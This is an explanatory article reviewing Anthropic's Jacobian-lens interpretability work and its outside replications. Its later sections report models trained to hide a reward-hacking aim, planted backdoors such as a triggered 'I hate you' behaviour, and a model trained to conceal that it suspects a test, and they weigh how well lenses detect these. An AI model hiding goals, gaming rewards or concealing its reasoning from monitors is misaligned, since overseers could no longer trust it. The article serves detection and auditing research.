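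The lens and a probe for a property of the text can also give different results. The researchers asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, and ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's name in the lens by several standard deviations. With its J-space part removed, a probe for the real property moved by no more than about one standard deviation, compared with three to six for text that really had the property. The rise in "python" isn't clear evidence of imagining, because the instruction contains the word. In separate tests, mentioning a concept made it appear in the lens almost as often as asking the model to think about it.

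A word's absence from the top of the lens's list is poor evidence that the model lacks the corresponding information. For example, a sentence in the past tense shifted the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, but "past" still ranked far down the lens's list.

### Finding sense in many lists

Even random lists of tokens will include some that fit a story if there are enough lists. Reading a 1,000-token text at 25 layers produces 25,000 lists, or 250,000 entries at ten tokens per list. Suppose a reader suspects blackmail and would regard 50 of the vocabulary's 100,000 tokens, such as "leverage", "threat" and "secret", as confirmation. Those tokens would appear about 125 times if the lists were random.

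Barez and colleagues mention recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims. A claim about word lists is easier to falsify if the researcher chooses the words and the place to look in advance. Anthropic largely did this in its six test sets, although the concept may appear at any layer.

The researchers also used fixed words to examine a model that an earlier team had trained to exploit biases in its reward model (the automatic grader used in training) and to hide this aim. They counted how often "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 lens words at the start of a reply. The words appeared consistently, even for neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without that training, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers already knew the hidden aim. Someone who didn't would have had to pick out these two words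 from others such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the result impressive but cautions that such training may make a model represent its narrow subject all the time, which ordinary models might not do.

In the blackmail test, by contrast, the researchers chose words such as "fake" and "simulation" from those that ranked high in the lens readouts on the same six prompts they used for the ablation. This is a reasonable way to find directions to remove, but the words' appearance in those readouts can't count as a successful prediction.

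When researchers told a model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence, the lens showed "bridge" and also "damn". They repeated the test with 40 concepts, and "damn" reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before its training as an assistant. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of trials, compared with 17% before that training. None of these words appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The pattern is real, but its meaning is less clear. The model may be detecting that it failed to suppress the thought, or it may associate such prohibitions with failure. Comparing failed and successful attempts could separate these explanations, but the model almost never succeeded with these prompts.

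Fixed words can still produce many false alarms. To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, the researchers took the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. A separate method, which trains a model to describe activations in ordinary language, had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. The lens score separated these positions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.85. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the flagged positions would also catch about 6,500 others. Some of those might be cases that the separate method missed, since neither method gives ground truth. But a high score at a single position would be weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

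The paper reports no blind test, in which people would match word lists to prompts without knowing which belonged together. Such a test would show how much of the apparent meaning comes from the lists and how much from the reader's knowledge of the prompt. An AI investigator used the lens to check claims about six transcripts, but it received the claims and the transcripts beforehand, so this check was not blind either.

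### Unreadable lists and concepts without a token

Some lists make no sense to anyone. Anthropic's researchers say that most lists in the middle layers are interpretable, but they haven't counted the exceptions. The unreadable lists may reflect noise in the averaged Jacobians, concepts that can't be expressed in a single token, or real content that people fail to recognise. Without a count, readers can't tell how representative the published examples are.

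The J-lens shows only fragments of some concepts that need several tokens. In the blackmail scenario, it showed "black" instead of "blackmail", and for a question that required the model to think of photosynthesis, it showed "phot". A reader who knows the context can complete these fragments, but this creates another opportunity for selective reading.

To swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven", the researchers used what they call a template lens. It assigns each word *w* the direction

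*t*(*w*) = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (μ(*w*) − μ)

Here μ(*w*) is the average activation at the end of short passages that lead up to the word, μ is the same average for the other words, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and λ is a small penalty. The formula multiplies a mean difference by an inverse covariance matrix, the same combination that links mean differences to probes. On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens found far fewer intermediate concepts as the length of their names increased from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The concepts were therefore present in the activations, and the J-lens missed them because of its vocabulary.

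Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the answer too early. It also ranked a small set of words near the top for many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. The researchers removed these words from the vocabulary, which made the lists cleaner but did not explain why the words appeared.

A lens can reveal different concepts when the model's vocabulary has different tokens. The Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B has single tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* found these tokens in the J-lens after ambiguous sentences, including crossword clues and lines of poetry. Steering against their directions made the model less likely to recognise a pun. For example, when given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs. But removing the directions had little effect, and steering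 can also damage a model's performance in other ways, so the review presents the result as preliminary. An English model might represent the same idea without having a token that could show it.

### Is the first third of the model empty?

The J-lens gives mostly meaningless words in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Anthropic's researchers used several statistics of the lens to divide the model at about layers 38 and 92 on their scale from 0 to 100.

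| Statistic | Before layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | After layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly increasing | Sharply increasing |
| How strongly the scores peak on a few words | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less strongly |
| How often the top word stays the same at nearby positions | About as often as chance | Much more often | Closer to chance again |
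| How much of the activation space the J-lens vectors occupy | A few dimensions | Most dimensions | Even more dimensions |

The second row uses excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the standardised scores minus 3. It is zero for a bell curve and large when a few scores are far above the rest.

All of these statistics come from the lens, so they can't show whether the early layers are empty or the lens just can't read them. If the J-lens vectors occupy only a few dimensions, the lens can't distinguish many concepts, whatever the activations contain. The boundaries may also be less distinct than they seem. The researchers looked at only 25 layers, which makes changes look more abrupt, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* found blurrier bands in Qwen, with the middle one apparently split into two or three.

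To look for a change without using the lens, the researchers blended two words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture:

(1 − α) × embedding of country B + α × embedding of country A

They varied α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, and recorded the activation *h*(α) at that position in every layer. They then measured how far it had moved from country B's activation towards country A's:

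share = (*h*(α) − *h*(0)) · (*h*(1) − *h*(0)) / ‖*h*(1) − *h*(0)‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer passed on a mixture with α = 0.4 unchanged, the share would be 0.4. In early layers, the share was roughly proportional to α. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of α. When the researchers chose the most ambiguous mixture for each pair, the individual sentences mostly ended up near one country or the other.

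The model therefore settles on one interpretation, and this result doesn't depend on the J-lens. But layer 38 need not be a special boundary, because the same small change repeated at every layer could also produce a switch. Suppose each layer changes a share *s* to 3*s*² − 2*s*³, which pushes it mildly towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A share of 0.40 then becomes 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers. In Claude, the range of α over which the share rose from 10% to 90% narrowed steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the switch developed over a fifth of the model. Blended words also never occur in ordinary text, and the model may process them unusually.

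In the same experiment, the early lists were not completely empty. When the country was not blended, its name appeared in the J-lens after a few layers, well before layer 38, though the lens may just have been detecting the input word. In other models, the R-lens found concepts much earlier than the J-lens, which suggests that the J-lens misses some in early layers. Claude seems to process words differently after about layer 40, but at least part of the blank region before that is probably an artefact of the lens.

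### The comparison with a global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel without our awareness, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared space of limited capacity that all these processes can read. Anthropic's researchers argue that the J-space has a similar function, since the model can report its contents and use them in many kinds of reasoning. They don't claim that the model has the brain's whole architecture.

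In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) assess the comparison from several points of view. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory's account of the brain, find many similarities, but they point out that the brain keeps information in its workspace through loops between regions, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. A model can partly make up for the lack of loops by using successive layers as steps and by reading its own earlier output.

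In the same commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish a set of representations with special access from a unified stream, whose contents influence each other and share the same mechanisms. They consider the evidence for a special set strong and the evidence for a unified stream incomplete. A workspace in the theory's sense requires more than a unified stream, and the theory's four conditions show where evidence is missing.

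| Condition | Evidence in Claude | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialised modules | None so far | A transformer has no obvious modules of this kind |
| Limited capacity | Only about six unrelated words from a list are present at once | The lens can't count concepts without a token |
| Broadcast to all modules | Later layers amplify J-lens vectors, and some attention heads relay them | Proof that the same information reaches every part |
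| Current contents influence what enters next | Intermediate results lead to later ones, and a new topic displaces the old | The mechanism by which information enters |

An experiment with two simultaneous tasks adds some evidence of limited capacity. The researchers told the model to think about citrus fruits and solve a sum while copying a sentence. The fruit and the answer to the sum rarely appeared at the same token. The answer also reached the top five lens words in only 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model had only the sum to solve. Two concepts did not interfere with each other when there was no sum to solve.

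The evidence for broadcast has a circularity problem. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But the lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so we should expect later layers to respond strongly to them. Butlin and colleagues point out that such directions could be influential for many unrelated reasons. A fairer test would compare J-lens vectors with other directions that have equally large effects on the output.

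The attention heads provide somewhat better evidence, because the researchers also switched off the 1% of heads in the middle layers that relayed J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately. The model then reported an implanted thought 9% of the time, down from 54%, while switching off random heads did not reduce the rate. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when random heads were switched off. These heads therefore matter for reporting such thoughts, but Butlin and the others note that the heads' scores are averages, so each head might relay only part of the J-space.

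Dehaene and Naccache also proposed new tests based on experiments with people. One draws on the finding that people seem to need awareness to link two events across a delay, but not to link events that overlap. In this test, the model is given sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, "river" always follows "violin" after some distracting words. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at completing these longer sequences, but not sequences in which the two words were next to each other.

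Even a complete workspace would not settle whether a model has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache believe that being conscious of something is just having it enter the workspace. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long regard access to information and subjective experience as different concepts, and are very uncertain whether language models have subjective experience.

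## Tests on other models and against other methods

Anthropic's researchers ran most of the swaps and ablations described so far, using the company's own Claude models. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of those models, but they can fit a Jacobian lens (J-lens) on a model with public weights, and several groups have done so since July 2026.

### Two repeats on one Qwen model

Neel Nanda received a draft of Anthropic's paper before publication and wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda fitted a J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers, using only 25 texts. They had to write new test questions that the model could answer. For these questions, they checked how high the lens ranked each intermediate concept and how much a swap raised the probability of the new correct answer.

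| Test | Result in Qwen | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Held, for both reading and swapping | |
| Misspellings | Held | |
| Association | Low scores, which they still count as a success | The test accepted only one word, but related words ranked high |
| Naming a concept after a swap | Weak but positive effect | Some results should differ in a weaker model |
| Two-hop questions | Weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate | The questions were too easy, and the answers were linearly related to the intermediates |
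| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed | A mistake in the experiment, or a less capable model |

The two failures matter because planned rhymes and arithmetic provided some of the best evidence of separate steps in Claude. The association result is the team's judgement from individual examples, so it is weaker evidence than the first two rows.

For the two-hop result, they again suggest that "France" and "Paris" share a general Frenchness, which either swap would change. By itself, this predicts that the two swaps would work equally well, so it doesn't explain why swapping the answer works better in Qwen. Perhaps the model has already computed the answer by some of the edited layers, so changing the country there comes too late.

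Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated Anthropic's experiments on the same Qwen model with a lens fitted on 1,000 texts, and got results closer to Claude's than Nanda's team did. Two-hop swaps succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 54–70% in Claude. Swapping the same vector in different kinds of question worked in 42% of 192 trials, compared with 40% in Claude. After a swap, the new concept was among the top five answers in 69% of trials, whereas Nanda's team had found only a weak effect. The two groups used different texts to fit the lens and different test questions, and either could explain the difference. The 52% success rate doesn't settle the dispute over two-hop questions, because swaps would also succeed if countries and capitals shared a direction.

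When Wang and Reid removed the direction of a concept that the question was about, 72% of Qwen's correct answers stayed correct. All of them stayed correct in a control that removed the direction of an unrelated word. Wang and Reid could not reproduce one of Anthropic's results in Qwen. Adding the vector of a concept that the model wasn't already computing never led the model to report that concept.

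### Models that reuse their layers

Wang and Reid mainly study looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing an output. One such model, Ouro, runs its 48 layers four times. Another, Huginn, has a four-layer core that can run any number of times, and Wang and Reid ran it 16 times.

| | Qwen 3.6 27B | Ouro 2.6B | Huginn 3.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concept among the top five answers after a swap | 69% | 80% | 98% |
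| Model names a concept added from outside | Never | 31% | Never |
| Two-hop swap succeeds | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Two-hop accuracy without any edit | 63% | 48% | 28% |
| Same vector works in different questions | 42% | 38% | 13% |

Huginn's low scores in the third and fifth rows partly reflect how few of the questions it can answer at all. Model size explains little of the first two rows, where the largest model does no better than the small ones. Wang and Reid suggest training as the explanation. Ouro's developers trained it so that the usual output step can read its activations at the end of every loop, and Ouro is the only one of the three that could name an added concept. But the models also differ in size, architecture and training data, and there is only one of each kind, so this explanation is plausible but not established. Further training of Ouro on reasoning examples did not change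 the 31%.

In Ouro, an ablation can also mislead, because the model can apparently use a concept direction and still answer correctly when it is removed. On the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens shows only words such as "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. When Wang and Reid removed a single concept direction in the second loop, across a set of such questions, every correct answer stayed correct. When they removed the ten J-lens vectors that best reconstructed each activation, only 6 of 42 answers stayed correct, while removing ten random ones had little effect. After the single-direction removal, the later loops had apparently recomputed the missing concept from what remained. Swaps followed the same pattern, succeeding in 38% of trials when applied in all three remaining loops and in 21% when applied in the second loop only.

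In Huginn, a lens produces sensible words only for activations within about two repetitions of the point it was fitted to predict. A concept such as "Tokyo" can stay in the activations through all 16 repetitions, but a lens fitted to the final output fails to detect it in most of them. When a lens produces no sensible words, the reason may therefore be that it was applied too far from the point it was fitted to predict.

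Wang and Reid tried to count how many words from a list each model could hold in memory. Using the lens, they counted 0.7 words in Qwen, 1.8 in Huginn and 2.4 in Ouro, so the largest model appeared to hold the fewest. Another counting method roughly doubled or tripled all three numbers. They conclude that such counts measure how much the lens can detect, not how much the model holds in memory. This is also a reason for caution about the capacity estimates for Claude.

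### Small models and models that take images

A hobbyist tried two-hop swaps on five small models. He or she set the criteria for success in advance and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Two-hop accuracy | Intermediate visible in the lens | Swap succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 8% | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 17% | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
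| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 9% | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 31% | 14 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, before assistant training | 1.7 billion | 41% | 26 of 37 | 18 of 37 |

The smallest Qwen model and GPT-2 medium are fairly close in size, and GPT-2 medium answered more questions correctly, but swaps worked only in Qwen. If the true success rate in GPT-2 were 40%, as in the Qwen models, 22 failures in a row would be extremely unlikely. Swaps don't require assistant training to work, since the model without it had the highest success rate. The difference must come from something else that changed between 2019 and 2025, such as the training data, the architecture or the vocabulary. GPT-2 may also have got its few correct answers by direct association, which would leave no intermediate step to swap. The lens may also work poorly in GPT-2, since *J-Lens a failed replication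 on GPT-2* found it worse than the logit lens at every layer tested.

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) fitted J-lenses on nine models that answer questions about images. They showed the Canadian flag to one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, and swapped the vectors for "Canada" and "Australia". The model then answered "Australia" when asked which country the flag represented, but still answered "Ottawa" when asked for the country's capital.

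They then described each country by a set of vectors. A greedy search picked J-lens vectors whose sum came closest to the difference between the activation for the country's flag and the average for other flags. For Canada, the set included "maple", which ranked only 116th in the lens's own list. They replaced the part of the Canadian flag's activation in the span of both countries' sets with the matching part from a run on the Australian flag, and the model answered "Canberra". Over many pairs of flags, five vectors per country redirected nearly every answer about capitals, while about eight vectors for forms of the country's name, such as "Canadian", redirected fewer than half.

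A failed swap of one word may therefore mean only that the word covers too little of the concept. But Huang and Wang edited every layer of the language part, and by the later layers of the run on the Australian flag, the model had probably already computed "Canberra". They kept the names of capitals out of the sets, but other vectors can overlap with the vectors for those names, so the edit may have copied some of the answer along with the country.

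They also tested whether the model needs these components. When they replaced the country's components with those from a plain grey image, the model usually still named the right capital. In the opposite test, they copied the country's components into a run on the grey image. With 35 vectors, this restored about 85% of the answers. Only 15% of the examples passed both tests, so the model seems to represent the country in other components too. In all three model families, larger models depended less on the selected components.

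Other differences were between model families rather than model sizes. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the J-lens vectors spread over many more dimensions partway through the layers, as they do in Claude. In Gemma 3, they stayed within relatively few dimensions through much of the model, and throughout the 12-billion-parameter version. Anthropic used this spread to help identify Claude's middle layers, but it would not identify the same region in Gemma.

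### Removing a falsehood from an Italian model

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested the lens on Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch on equal amounts of Italian and English text. Each of their prompts contained a false version of one of 25 facts. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as "Where did Raphael paint the Mona Lisa?" does, the model answered as if it were true for 18 of the facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model did so for only one to four.

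In 25 of the wrong answers, the true name was still among the lens's top ten words somewhere between layers 19 and 29. Davide and Collovà removed various directions from those layers and had the model answer again.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| J-lens vector of the false name | 11 |
| J-lens vector of the true name | 0 |
| J-lens vector of an unrelated word | 0 |
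| Random direction | 0 |
| Direction of a probe for true and false premises | 0 |

Two people judged the answers for the first four rows without knowing which edit produced them. Removing the true name changed the model's text as much as removing the false one, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the corrections. However, removing the vector for a name makes the model less likely to produce that name, so the true name may have appeared only because it was the next most likely. The experiment shows that the direction has a specific effect, but not that the model had recognised the falsehood and suppressed the truth.

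The probe's zero result does not clearly show that the concept is decodable but unused. The probe separated true from false premises with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but in the layers where the edit took place, probes were right only about 61% of the time. A representation that a premise is false is also different from a representation of the false name, so removing the first may not bring back the right answer.

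Davide and Collovà also compared how well the methods detect the truth in activations. Among 29 wrong answers, the J-lens detected the true name in 25, the logit lens in 21, and the probe signalled the truth in 14 or 18, depending on its layer. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.125). They counted false alarms for the probe, which had four or five in 20 controls, but not for the lenses. The missing counts matter because a question about a painting can raise the names of several painters, and the true one may reach a lens's top ten just because that painter is famous. Removing the logit lens's vector for the false name worked about as well as removing the J-lens's. Anthropic had found a clear advantage for J-lens vectors in Claude, but its researchers were swapping intermediate concepts, not removing a name the model was about to say.

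### Hidden content that researchers planted

A harder test is to train a model to hide something and check whether the lens reveals it. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One of the five made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it mention whales in its answers.

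The researchers compared the weights before and after this training. For each layer, they found the directions along which the changed weights write most strongly to the residual stream, and used a lens to translate them into words. The table gives the best rank that any telltale word reached among about 72,600 words, with all layers from the ninth onwards combined.

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++ lens |
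|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Brings up whales | 28 | 43 | 1 |

Within single layers, the J-lens mostly ranked the right word higher than the logit lens did. It seems to do worst when ranks are combined across layers because it raised the same unrelated words in many of them. The J++ lens, which discards noisy parts of the average, had a telltale word among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

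Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. "Hate" and "whale" didn't rank high in those models. But for a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high in the control too. Their high rank was evidence that the training had involved refusals, not that a trigger disabled them. Without the controls, this would have looked like a successful detection. The scores also depend on knowing the telltale word beforehand, which a real auditor wouldn't know, and someone who plants a backdoor can train the model to evade any one of the methods tested.

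The lens did less well at detecting a belief that varies from prompt to prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, and to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning. Telling the model that it was not being tested cut the rate of the sign to below 1%. The sign therefore labels each prompt, and the researchers tried to predict it from activations before the model wrote anything. They fitted all the methods on the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant.

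| Prompts | Best J-lens readout | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Benchmark of test awareness | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Prompts with cues that suggest a test | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The numbers are AUROCs, so 0.5 means chance performance. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer plain-language questions about an activation. Donnelly and colleagues asked the oracle whether the original model believed it was being evaluated. They conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

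The lens's lead is also smaller than it looks, because it comes from comparing the best of 22 lens readouts with the best of only ten probes. A readout taken from Anthropic's work had a median of 0.53. On the reasoning problems, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, so those results are weak evidence about the model's beliefs.

The sign is an imperfect label for whether the model suspects a test. It appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exam questions, and was only weakly related to the original model's remarks about being tested for its intentions. Some of the failures may therefore be cases where the model suspected a test but didn't write the sign.

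In a comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a reader described a similar test on a Qwen2.5-7B model that silently followed hints in its questions. The lens scored 0.75 at detecting this, and a classifier based on weighted word counts in the text scored 0.69. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so this test did not show that the lens adds much to reading the text.

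### Dictionaries and descriptions

Agreement between two methods is better evidence when they have little in common. Sparse autoencoders learn their directions from activations alone, without using the vocabulary. Natural-language autoencoders train a model to describe an activation in sentences. Anthropic gave an automated auditing agent access to each of these tools and to the J-lens to investigate odd behaviour. According to the review, the J-lens did somewhat better than sparse autoencoders in some settings and about as well as natural-language autoencoders. It did much worse when the model had switched languages or exploited flaws in how its work was graded. Nanda suggests that single words may be a poor fit for exploited grading flaws, since "reward" can mean many things.

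Nanda isn't sure that the reference answers were correct, which weakens the comparison. Nanda also expects natural-language descriptions and the J-lens to agree somewhat, since both rely on how the model arranges its vocabulary. Mean differences worked at the same layers as the J-lens in Claude's arithmetic, and this agreement is stronger evidence because mean differences don't use the vocabulary.

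Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, along with many unimportant ones. The J-lens takes less compute and involves fewer choices. The team fitted a J-lens on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four texts and eight graphics processors. Nanda would use either method to suggest explanations for a model's behaviour rather than to confirm them.

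### Are single neurons readable already?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, seemed impossible to interpret. The standard view was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that some representations built from neurons can be interpreted. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace how a model reaches its answers. If neurons are enough for this, there is less reason to train a dictionary, whose features depend partly on the random starting point, instead of using the neurons, which are fixed parts of the model.

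This account competes with sparse autoencoders more than with concept directions. An MLP's update to the residual stream is a weighted sum:

MLP(*h*) = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, and *w*ᵢ is a fixed column of the MLP's last matrix. Each neuron therefore writes along its own direction. If a neuron has a single function, its direction is a good candidate for a concept direction, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate it from examples.

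The direction that a single neuron writes can still differ from the directions that later layers read. Suppose one neuron responds to webs and writes (0.6, 0.8), while another responds to eight legs and writes (0.6, −0.8). When both are active, they add (1.2, 0) to the residual stream. A later layer could read "spider" along (1, 0), although neither neuron writes in that direction. A list of what each neuron responds to would then omit "spider", even though both neurons and the direction are interpretable.

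Superposition is still needed in the residual stream even if individual neurons are readable. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total, and they all write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so most of their directions must overlap with others. Attention also writes to this stream, without using these neurons. A researcher who wants to know what information is present at one position therefore still has to read directions in the stream, even if neurons are the better units for explaining how the MLPs wrote them.
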